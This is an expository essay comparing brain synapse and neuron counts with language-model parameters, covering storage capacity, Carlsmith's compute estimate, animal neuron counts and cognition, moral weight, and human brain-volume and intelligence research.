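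Synapses with fewer distinguishable strengths do not necessarily store less. In the mathematical models in Barrett and van Rossum's *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008), synapses with a few fixed strengths stored about as much as synapses with continuous ones, as long as each neuron had fewer than a certain number of synapses. That limit was about the number that real neurons have.

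### A comparison of storage

A parameter commonly occupies 8 or 16 bits of computer memory, but a model can't fill all of that with information from its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could reproduce them only by storing them. As the amount of data grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

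With these figures, 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each could store 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The brain's capacity is then about 130 times the model's, close to the ratio of the raw counts. Other defensible inputs change the result considerably:

| Synapses | Bits per synapse | Brain's total (trillion bits) | Multiple of the model's 3.6 trillion bits |
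|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 4.7 | 470 | 131 |
| 100 trillion | 2 | 200 | 56 |
| 100 trillion | 1 | 100 | 28 |
| 1,000 trillion | 4.7 | 4,700 | 1,306 |

The brain is ahead in every row, but the two figures per unit measure different things. Morris's team measured how much a trained model could reproduce, while Bartol's team measured how many sizes a synapse could have. A synapse has some size whether or not it has learned anything, so its 4.7 bits are more comparable to the 8 or 16 bits of memory that a parameter occupies than to the 3.6 bits that a parameter retains. Hinton put a human life at 2 billion seconds. To fill 470 trillion bits in that time, a person would have to learn 235,000 bits every second. That is far more than anyone can take in by reading, and people forget most of what they perceive.

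The comparison also applies a measurement from one small part of the rat brain to every synapse in the human brain, and it leaves out a way of storing information that favours the brain. In most artificial networks, the designers fix which units connect to which, and training changes only the weights. Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the choice of where a synapse grows as stored information. Nowinski calculates that even a compressed record of which neurons a synapse joins takes 72 bits, about 15 times as much as a record of its strength. But much of that wiring may be accidental, and an exact record would then include a lot of detail that doesn't affect what a person knows or can do.

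### What a single neuron computes

A synapse might contribute more than a parameter if it belongs to a more capable neuron. The artificial neuron described earlier adds up its weighted inputs and applies one fixed function. In a biological neuron, signals that arrive close together on one branch of a dendrite can reinforce each other before they reach the cell body, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at nearby synapses.

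In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much this adds. They fed many patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. Accurate prediction required a network with five to eight layers. A single hidden layer was enough when they removed the simulation's NMDA receptors, which help nearby inputs reinforce each other.

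Human neurons may be more complex than rodent ones. *Of mice and men* compared a common type of cortical neuron in humans and mice and found that the human cells had many more dendritic branches.

Such results don't imply that the brain's real parameter count is far above 100 trillion, as people sometimes conclude. A network that imitates a neuron needs extra parameters to reproduce the cell's fixed physical behaviour as well as anything the cell has learned. A brain can also need far more parts than a machine to do the same task. A person needs a pencil, several minutes and a brain with tens of billions of neurons to do what a pocket calculator does with two ten-digit numbers, but nobody would measure the calculator's power by the number of neurons it takes to replace it. Beniaguev and colleagues' study does establish that biological and artificial neurons are not interchangeable.

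A count of synapses leaves out the brain's 85 billion or so non-neuronal cells. Most are glial cells, and the rest include cells of the blood vessels. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom noted in a 2008 report on brain simulation, cited by AI Impacts, that chemical signalling in glia usually takes seconds or more, much longer than electrical signalling in neurons. Glia are therefore unlikely to contribute much to recognising a face or understanding a sentence, both of which take well under a second, but they could still influence slower processes such as learning.

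### How often each connection works

A count of connections also doesn't show how often each one is used. In the simplest case, a language model uses every parameter once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second uses each parameter 50 times a second. A typical synapse is used much less often. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses a range of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, averaged over the whole brain.

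At that rate, 100 trillion synapses pass on between 10 and 100 trillion signals a second. A model with a trillion parameters, writing 50 tokens a second, uses its weights 50 trillion times a second, which is within the brain's range even though the brain has 100 times as many connections. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses, its rate would be 2 to 20 times the model's. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers their rate, but a model reading a long document can process many tokens at once, which raises it.

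When a signal arrives, a synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass it on, so one signal gives little information about how strong the connection is. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases its chemical one time in ten needs about 1,300 signals to average out this randomness to the precision they had measured. At one signal per second, that takes almost 22 minutes, while a computer can read a parameter exactly in a tiny fraction of a second. The brain may partly compensate by combining many unreliable synapses at once, but this uses up some of its lead in numbers.

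### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing power would be enough to do everything the human brain can do. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second (one such operation is a FLOP). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relied on most multiplies three quantities:

synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

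For the number of synapses he used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and for the signals 0.1 to 1 per second. The last quantity is how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal. If a signal simply adds the synapse's weight to the neuron's running total, one FLOP is enough. An upper value of 100 leaves room for more complicated processes in synapses and dendrites. The extremes are:

- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
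- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The high end is 10,000 times the low end. A factor of 10 comes from the number of synapses, another 10 from the rate of signals, and 100 from the FLOP per signal. A perfect count of the brain's synapses would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty. Most of it is about how much each synapse and neuron computes, which premise 2 covers.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. He stressed that these were personal judgements, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower numbers.

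Carlsmith's main method estimates how much computation would be enough to do tasks roughly as the brain does them. That much may not be required, because a different design might do the same tasks with much less.

His figures estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the same tasks as the brain. They are not the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, and they do not depend on the brain working by multiplying and adding many-digit numbers, which it does not do. The answer would be different for a computer that had to copy every neuron, or one that had to match people only at arithmetic.

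Having the right software is a demanding requirement. In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could perform around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10¹⁷. Machines within or above Carlsmith's range therefore already existed, but none of them could do everything that people do. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it, which matters for the forecasts that later researchers built on his work. A computer also needs enough memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every step.

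### One synapse in parameters

The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse depends on whether one compares storage or speed. A synapse that stores 4.7 bits holds as much as about 1.3 parameters at 3.6 bits each, and a synapse that stores 1 bit holds as much as about 0.3. Treating synapses and parameters as equal in storage is therefore a tolerable approximation, provided that capacity means the same thing for both. The ratio is very different for speed. A parameter that a model uses 50 times a second does as much work as 50 to 500 synapses that each pass on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second.

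Comparing by function means finding how many parameters an artificial network needs to do the job of a given piece of brain. Carlsmith tried a version of this, measured in FLOP/s, by looking at AI systems that do some of the work of the retina or the visual cortex and scaling up to the whole brain. He gave the results less weight, partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The number of parameters needed probably also varies with the task, and it falls whenever engineers get the same performance from a smaller network. This comparison matters most for intelligence, but it is the one that lacks a reliable conversion rate.

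## Do animals with more neurons think better?

Premise 3 of the connection-count argument is that intelligence rises with the number of units, even across different kinds of system. Researchers can test this by giving the same problems to many animal species, whose brains vary greatly in size and structure. The comparison has to use neurons because whole-brain synapse counts exist only for very small animals such as the fruit fly, whereas researchers have used Herculano-Houzel's method to count neurons in more than 200 vertebrate species. Neurons are a good substitute for synapses only if species have similar numbers of synapses per neuron, and that number differs between some species.

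### Herculano-Houzel's thesis

Herculano-Houzel argues that the best anatomical guide to an animal's cognitive ability is the number of neurons in its pallium, without adjusting for body size. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and includes the cerebral cortex in mammals and its counterpart in birds. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, she and her co-authors add that neurons in associative areas, which are not devoted to a single sense or to movement, matter most. They reason that a cortex with more neurons can process information in more complex ways.

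Brain size is a poor guide to this number because neurons differ in size. As the cortex gains neurons from one species to the next, its mass M grows with the number of neurons N roughly as follows:

- primates: M ∝ N^1.09
- other mammals: M ∝ N^1.58

A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a primate's cortex about 12 times heavier, but makes another mammal's cortex about 38 times heavier. Large primates have far more cortical neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size. The table combines counts from the whale paper with counts for carnivores from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*. Many of these counts come from only one or two animals.

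| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| Brown bear | 315 | 0.25 |
| Lion | 199 | 0.55 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Dog | 86 | 0.53 |
| Cat | 35 | 0.25 |

Humans rank third in this table by brain mass but first by number of cortical neurons. They have about twice as many as gorillas and orangutans, which have an estimated 8 to 9 billion. Humans have this lead because they have the largest primate brain. Their cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate cortex of its mass.

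The ranking's plausibility is weak evidence for the thesis, since people would probably have rejected a measure that did not put humans first. A more informative test is whether the counts predict how animals behave. The brown bear in the table has no more cortical neurons than the cat, though its cortex is about nine times heavier, so the thesis implies that bears should be no better than cats at solving problems. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that very few studies have directly compared neuron counts with cognitive performance, and they consider it too early to call the counts the best available predictor.

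### Small brains with many neurons

The best evidence for the thesis comes from birds. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes a self-control experiment by Can Kabadayi and colleagues. Animals first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and an animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the side of the tube. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large. Jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large.

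Among the ten bird species in the analysis, those with larger brains did better, but brain size could not explain why birds did about as well as primates. In this experiment, the modest form of premise 3 of the connection-count argument held for brain size, and the ambitious form failed.

Neuron counts seemed to offer a way to defend the ambitious form. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, which include crows and ravens. According to Chappell, they found that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and that a larger share of the neurons is in the forebrain than in mammals. The birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, perhaps because flight favours a light brain.

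This narrows the gap between ravens and chimpanzees but probably doesn't close it. In primates, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.13, so a chimpanzee, whose brain is 25 times as large as a raven's, should have about 17 times as many neurons as a primate with a raven-sized brain. If a raven has twice as many as that smaller primate, the chimpanzee still has eight or nine times as many as the raven. The difference is smaller in the forebrain, which holds a larger share of the neurons in birds than in primates. But if ravens really think as well as chimpanzees with fewer neurons, something besides the number of neurons must be helping them.

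A single task is a narrow basis for comparing minds. Practice also improved the scores of some of the birds, though none of the crows or ravens. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports how eight hand-raised ravens did on a wider range of problems, adapted from a set of tests that other researchers had used on chimpanzees, orangutans and human children. In one physical task, a raven saw two strands of wool, one visibly broken, and could get a peanut only by pulling the intact one. In one social task, a person looked at or pointed to the cup that hid some food.

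The ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, and their scores changed little. They did about as well as the apes on quantities and on "theory of mind", slightly worse on causes and communication, and clearly worse on tracking objects in space. The label "theory of mind" overstates what was tested, because the tasks included following a person's gaze, which Pika's team describes as only a precursor to understanding other minds.

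Results from other animals make it harder to attribute the ravens' success to neuron number. Pika and colleagues mention a study in which baboons and long-tailed macaques scored about as well as great apes on the original tests, although a chimpanzee has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a baboon. Children aged two and a half did better than chimpanzees on the social tasks but about the same on the physical ones. Either large differences in neuron number matter little for these skills, or the tests are too coarse to detect the effect. If the tests are too coarse, the ravens' similar scores are also weak evidence that they are as intelligent as apes.

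A 2022 study of wild birds provides more direct support. Daniel Sol and colleagues compared neuron counts with feeding innovations, such as eating a new food or finding a new way to get a familiar one. They also accounted for shared ancestry, because closely related species tend to resemble each other. Five crow species with many neurons and many innovations, for instance, may reflect a single evolutionary change, so they should not count as five independent confirmations.

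Caspar and colleagues know of no other study that combines this precaution with measured neuron counts. They accept that neuron numbers predicted innovation, but note that both the absolute number and the number relative to body size were linked to cognition. Sol's results therefore support a connection between neurons and behaviour in birds, but they do not show that the absolute number is the right measure or that the same relationship holds between birds and mammals.

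### Elephants and bees

The African elephant is a problem for the idea that the total number of neurons in an animal's brain predicts how well it thinks. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a human's. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, about a third as many as in the human cortex.

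Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, but the elephant has about 45. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the extra neurons control the trunk or help elephants communicate with very low sounds. She assumes that cerebellar neurons beyond the usual ratio serve the senses and movement, not cognition.

That assumption is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If a neuron's location determines how much it contributes to intelligence, the total number of neurons is the wrong quantity to compare. The same objection applies to the human total, because most human neurons are also in the cerebellum. Each time researchers narrow the count, from the brain to the cortex and then to its associative areas, the thesis fits more of the known cases but becomes harder to refute.

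The elephant is a less clear counterexample if we count connections instead of neurons. Most cerebellar neurons have far fewer synapses than cortical ones, so the elephant's lead over humans may be much smaller in synapses than in neurons, or may disappear.

Conversely, some animals with few neurons have abilities that scientists had thought required a large brain. A honeybee has about a million neurons, one for every 16,000 in the human cortex. Yet Adam Shriver, in a summary for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes that bees behave flexibly, play, and recognise objects across the senses, for example by sight after only touching them. Caspar and colleagues report that some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of primates.

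According to Shriver, how much a brain can process depends not just on its number of neurons but also on how many connections each neuron has, how far and how fast signals travel, and how soon a neuron can fire again. Small brains have an advantage in that their signals travel shorter distances.

These abilities show that a brain can perform some demanding tasks with very few neurons, so we can't safely infer from a low count that an animal lacks a particular ability. The same abilities don't show that bees equal apes across a wide range of tasks. A larger brain might still let an animal remember more, learn a greater variety of things, or combine its abilities in more ways.

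### Recounting a whale

Critics of Herculano-Houzel's thesis could long point to whales as a stronger counterexample. Earlier researchers had estimated about 13 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale. The pilot whale estimate is over twice the human number, but there is no good behavioural evidence that pilot whales are more intelligent than people.

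In 2014 Herculano-Houzel's group predicted, from the counts for related land mammals such as giraffes, that even a pilot whale's cortex would have only around 3 billion neurons. To test this reasoning, she and her colleagues divided the right half of an adult male minke whale's cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each and doubled the total. This gave 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion expected for a non-primate cortex of that mass. A primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion.

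The older minke figure of 12.8 billion came from counting neurons in small frames on thin slices of tissue. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* attributes the discrepancy to sparse sampling. The earlier team examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame. Their estimate for glial cells, which are more numerous, agrees fairly well with the new count.

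That agreement suggests that the new method did not destroy cells on a large scale. It doesn't rule out that the antibody used to identify neurons missed some, because miscounting 10 billion neurons as other cells would hardly change the whale's total of 133 billion non-neuronal cortical cells. However, the antibody worked as expected in the same whale's cerebellum, where the team found 54 billion neurons.

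The new count comes from one animal, but individual variation is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. A more important limitation is that the minke's old figure was already below the human one. The pilot whale was the species that seemed to exceed humans by a wide margin, and its lower number is still a prediction. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, put whales and elephants at 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons, higher than Herculano-Houzel's figures but still below the human range. Caspar and colleagues cited whales against Herculano-Houzel's thesis in 2024 but withdrew the example after the minke count appeared.

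The recount removes an objection to the thesis but does not test it. Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors infer from neuron counts that whales' cognitive capacity lies between that of monkeys and great apes, but they did not test any whales.

They also give reasons why equal numbers of neurons might not mean equal ability. A minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's, and fewer of the spines on which synapses form. All of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about 35% of those in its hoofed relatives. A whale's neurons may therefore have fewer connections and spend more of their energy keeping the brain warm.

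### Tyrannosaurus rex

If neuron counts reliably indicated intelligence, scientists could use them to study animals whose behaviour nobody can observe. Herculano-Houzel tried this with dinosaurs in 2023. She argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* may have been as intelligent as a baboon, able to use tools and pass on knowledge culturally (University of Alberta, *T. rex about as smart as your average crocodile*, 2024).

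She estimated the brain's mass from the size of the cavity that had held it, then used the density of neurons in living birds to calculate how many neurons the forebrain contained. She compared that number with counts for living animals and inferred a similar level of cognition.

In *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues challenged every stage of this reasoning, starting with the brain's size. A bird's brain nearly fills its skull cavity, but a large crocodile's or alligator's fills only 31% to 42%, and the rest holds membranes, blood vessels and fluid. The shape of the *T. rex* cavity suggests that its brain did not fill it either. For one skull with a 382-millilitre cavity, Herculano-Houzel estimated a brain of 343 grams, whereas Caspar's team estimated 118 to 160 grams.

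Caspar's team also objected to using birds as the model for neuron density. *T. rex* lacked the enlarged, skull-filling forebrain of dinosaurs more closely related to birds. Herculano-Houzel had justified the choice partly by arguing that relative brain size distinguished warm-blooded dinosaurs from cold-blooded ones. Caspar's team replied that warm-bloodedness probably evolved long before *T. rex* and its relatives, and that it has no consistent relationship with neuron density. Her method also classified one flying reptile as both warm-blooded and cold-blooded, because it appeared in her data under two names, and she did not correct her statistics for shared ancestry.

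The two groups' estimates for that one skull show how much depends on these choices:

| Assumed brain mass | Forebrain neurons at reptile density | Forebrain neurons at bird density |
|---|---|---|
| 343 grams (Herculano-Houzel) | 0.45 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 160 grams (Caspar, upper) | 0.34 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 118 grams (Caspar, lower) | 0.28 billion | 1.3 billion |

The highest estimate is almost 12 times the lowest. Whether one assumes the neuron density of birds or reptiles changes the result by a factor of four to seven, more than the brain's size does. With bird density, even Caspar's upper brain mass gives 1.6 billion neurons, close to the 1.7 billion in a rhesus monkey's cortex. Correcting the brain's size therefore doesn't refute the comparison with monkeys unless one also rejects bird density or denies that similar neuron counts imply similar cognition.

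Caspar's team concluded that neuron counts are a flawed proxy for the cognition of extinct animals. Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, disagreed, arguing that forebrain neuron counts would be informative about dinosaur cognition if anyone could estimate them. But they did not argue for monkey-like cognition in *T. rex*. They called Herculano-Houzel's view somewhat reductive, criticised both sides' methods, and recommended studying cognition in living animals alongside its neural basis.

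In December 2025, Caspar and colleagues replied that they had never denied a link between neurons and cognition, but doubted that it was strong enough to reveal how an extinct animal behaved. Jensen's team had cited 16 articles to show a close link, but according to the reply, none dealt directly with neuron counts and most focused on measures of brain size relative to the body.

In the reply's analysis, body mass alone explained 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals, about 90% among primates, 60% among all birds, and about 88% among parrots and songbirds. Humans and ravens have about as many neurons as expected for their body mass within their own groups. A *T. rex* weighing several tonnes could therefore have had many neurons simply because it was large, and a high count would not need to be explained by intelligence.

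This weakens the inference from neurons to intelligence but doesn't refute it. Neurons that a species gained as its body grew might still help it think. The relationship between body size and neuron count also varies between groups. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which compiles counts for 251 species, reports that birds' brains average about six times the size expected for a reptile of the same body mass, and mammals' about eight times. Both groups also have more densely packed neurons than reptiles.

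Even within one group, the pattern does not always hold. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that the lion weighed nine times as much as the average dog but had almost the same number of cortical neurons, and the still heavier brown bear had half as many. The exception is only suggestive, because the study included one lion and one bear, but it fits Herculano-Houzel's view that neuron number can vary independently of body size.

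By the end of the exchange, Caspar's and Jensen's teams agreed that estimates of dinosaur neuron numbers are too vague to show how complex dinosaur cognition was, so the *T. rex* case can't confirm or refute the thesis. It does show that comparing distant kinds of brain requires knowing how much the neurons contribute to behaviour, as well as how many there are. For *T. rex*, the only evidence of that contribution came from other animals with differently organised brains.

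### Neuron counts and moral weight

Some people use neuron counts to estimate an animal's moral weight, which is how much its welfare matters relative to that of another animal or a human. People with a limited budget for reducing suffering need a way to compare species, and neuron counts provide one. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Shriver puts the average chicken at 220 million neurons. Humans have about 390 times as many, so on the simplest version of this method, a unit of human welfare counts 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare.

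The choice of multiplier can change practical advice. Shriver quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who noted that cows have about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens and that most people value cows about ten times as much. Alexander rounded the multiplier up to 20. If a cow counts as much as 20 chickens, someone who switched from eating only chicken to only beef would spare the equivalent of 60 chickens a year, because one cow provides so much more meat.

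The philosopher William MacAskill defended weighting animals' interests by neuron count as a rough rule in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He reasoned that pain results from the activity of neurons, so it should not matter more when those neurons are spread across hundreds of chickens than when they belong to one human. He used neurons as a measure of how much experience there is, so his argument doesn't depend on humans being more intelligent than chickens.

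Shriver considers three ways to justify the practice. One is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. He doubts both claims. Most people would reject the idea that a child's pain matters less because the child scores lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may also reduce suffering, for instance when a person knows that their pain will soon end. But it may increase suffering too, since an animal that can anticipate pain may suffer before the pain begins.

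Another justification, closer to MacAskill's, is that more neurons produce more consciousness or more intense feelings. Shriver finds little support for this in brain research. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in a particular region, while others link more pain with less brain volume. Scientists cannot reliably measure a person's pain from a brain scan, and Shriver argues that the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons. Most of this evidence comes from comparing people with each other, so it cannot rule out an effect across the much larger range of neuron counts from a bee to a human.

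The remaining justification, which Shriver accepts, is that morally important abilities require a minimum number of neurons. To feel pain, an animal probably needs at least a representation of its body, a way to register intensity, and a connection to behaviour. But bees show that such thresholds can be very low, and Shriver argues that researchers should test directly for the relevant abilities where they can. Defenders of neuron counts can answer that scientists have tested only a small fraction of species, and that people who must act now need some way to estimate the rest.

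Shriver proposes a weighted score that includes neuron count as one of many factors, alongside evidence about specific abilities. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each factor deserves, and he acknowledges that developing such a score is difficult.

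## Do people with more neurons or synapses think better?

Species differ in how their brains are organised as well as in how many neurons they have. All people have the same basic kind of brain, so comparing people is a cleaner test of premise 3 of the connection-count argument, at least in its modest form. If having more neurons or synapses makes one kind of brain more intelligent, people with more of them should do better on intelligence tests on average. But neuron counts seem to differ between people by a factor of about two at most, so a weak effect among people wouldn't rule out a strong one across a hundredfold difference.

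### Brain volume and test scores

Nobody can count a living person's neurons, so most researchers measure brain volume instead, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They calculate the correlation between volume and test scores, written r, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if a straight line predicts the scores perfectly. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people. For healthy people, r was 0.24.

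Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that brain volume accounts for, which is 0.24² = 0.058, or about 6%. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average should score about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. Knowing a person's brain volume reduces the typical error in guessing their IQ only from 15 points to 15 × √(1 − 0.058) = 14.6 points. If two people have different brain volumes, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58% of the time.

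The first MRI study, in 1991, reported a much stronger correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, but estimates fell as samples grew. One likely reason, according to *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018), is that researchers published weak results less often. It cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and others, in which the average correlation was 0.30 in published reports but only 0.17 in unpublished ones.

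Other researchers think the low estimates are misleading because short or crude intelligence tests make the correlation look weaker than it is. In 2017 Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates reanalysed a subset of the data and concluded that the correlation with high-quality tests is about 0.40, which would account for 16% of the variation. Pietschnig and colleagues also found higher correlations with better tests. But when they repeated their analysis in 432 defensible ways, varying which samples they included and how they combined them, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The highest of these accounts for only 14% of the variation.

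Nave's team avoided the problem of unpublished results by committing to an analysis plan in advance. They used brain scans and test scores from 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The test gave people two minutes to answer up to 13 reasoning questions. After the team adjusted for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, the correlation was 0.19. Adding brain volume to those factors explained only a further 2.1% of the variation in scores. This is less than the 3.6% obtained by squaring the correlation, because brain volume overlaps with what the other factors already predict. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points.

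Such a short test is unreliable, and correcting for that would raise the correlation to as much as 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests to get a better measure. It found a correlation of 0.276 in 18,426 people, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

These studies are strong evidence that brain volume and test scores are related, but they don't establish why. Nave and colleagues note that using the brain may change its anatomy, and that people with larger brains may have had better schools or health care that the adjustments missed. IQ scores are also relative to other people's, so even if an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain caused a 2-point increase, that would give no scale for comparing people with a machine.

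### From volume to neurons

A larger brain does not necessarily have more neurons. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* notes that dendrites and axons make up most of the cortex's volume, while cell bodies take up only a small part. As dendrites grow during childhood, the cortex gets bigger and its neurons move further apart. Extra volume can therefore come from larger neurons, more neurons, or other tissue such as glia. The total that Nave's team used also included the fluid in and around the brain.

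No large study has measured both neuron number and intelligence in the same people, because counting neurons means dissolving the brain. Among the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while one weighing 1,386 grams had 62 billion. Five brains are too few to rule out a relationship between brain weight and neuron number in the wider population, but they give little reason to assume one.

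This uncertainty could also favour the connection-count argument, because an imprecise proxy can make a strong relationship look weak. Suppose brain volume predicts scores only because it reflects neuron number, and the correlation between volume and neuron number is 0.5. The correlation between neuron number and scores would then be 0.24/0.5 = 0.48, and neuron number would account for 23% of the variation in scores. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

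Sex differences are a reason to doubt that brain size has a strong effect of its own on intelligence. Men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence. The review suggests that other features of brain structure and connectivity compensate for the size difference.

### Children have more synapses than adults

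Synapse numbers change so much during a person's life that comparing people of different ages is a stronger test than comparing adults with each other. In 1979 Peter Huttenlocher and colleagues used an electron microscope to measure synaptic density, the number of synapses in a given volume of tissue, in part of the frontal cortex of 21 people who had died at ages from birth to 90. *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases* summarises the results. Newborns had about the same density as adults. Density peaked between ages 1 and 2 at about 50% above the adult average, fell until age 16, and then stayed level until people were in their early seventies.

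Huttenlocher's sample included only one person between the ages of 15 and 32, so it could not show when the decline ended. *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex* (Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues, 2011) filled that gap. The team stained neurons from people who had died between birth and age 91 and counted the spines, where most excitatory synapses form, along 50-micrometre lengths of dendrite. Spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level. It began to fall around puberty and levelled off at about age 30.

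Synapse density can fall without any synapses disappearing, because the same synapses spread out as the brain grows. But dendrites in this region reach their adult length by about age 3, so after that, halving the number of spines per micrometre halves the number on each neuron. By this reasoning, *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells* puts the peak in the total number of spines at about 2 to 3 years of age.

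Neuroscientists call this loss of synapses pruning. If more synapses meant greater intelligence, a three-year-old should reason and plan better than a thirty-year-old, since both abilities depend heavily on the prefrontal cortex. Petanjek and colleagues acknowledge that losing synapses during the years when people learn the most may seem paradoxical. They favour Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin's explanation from the 1970s, that the brain first grows too many synapses and its activity then determines which ones survive. Learning consists partly of keeping some connections and losing others, so ability can grow as the total falls.

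Defenders of counting can reasonably reply that a three-year-old has had much less experience than an adult, and that a surplus of synapses may make it easier to learn. Petanjek's team links the period of pruning to a window in which people are especially good at acquiring languages and mathematical skills. Small children may not be an exception to premise 3 if intelligence means learning from little experience, but they are a clear exception if it means the range of problems a person can solve.

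Age is also an imperfect test because much else changes as children grow. Researchers cannot stop a healthy child's pruning to see the effect, but some developmental disorders offer a rough substitute. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences*, cite work linking insufficient pruning and excess synapses to conditions that involve low intelligence, including Down's syndrome. These conditions also affect the brain in many other ways, and Genç's team advises great caution in applying such findings to healthy people.

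### Sparser branches or larger neurons

Genç's team found that healthy adults with less densely packed cortical fibres scored slightly higher on pattern-completion puzzles. The researchers used a type of MRI that tracks how water moves through tissue. Dendrites and axons restrict that movement, so the scans can estimate how densely these fibres fill the cortex and how widely their directions vary. The team treated a wide spread of directions as a sign of more branching. They compared both measures with puzzle scores in 259 people, then repeated the analysis with data from another 498.

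| Measure of the cortex | Correlation with scores, 259 people | Correlation with scores, 498 people |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Density of fibres | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Spread of fibre directions | −0.21 | −0.15 |

People with higher scores tended to have a larger cortex with sparser, less branched fibres. Genç and colleagues suggest that a brain with fewer unnecessary connections can separate signals from noise more easily and uses less energy. That would fit earlier findings that people with higher scores often show less brain activity while solving problems.

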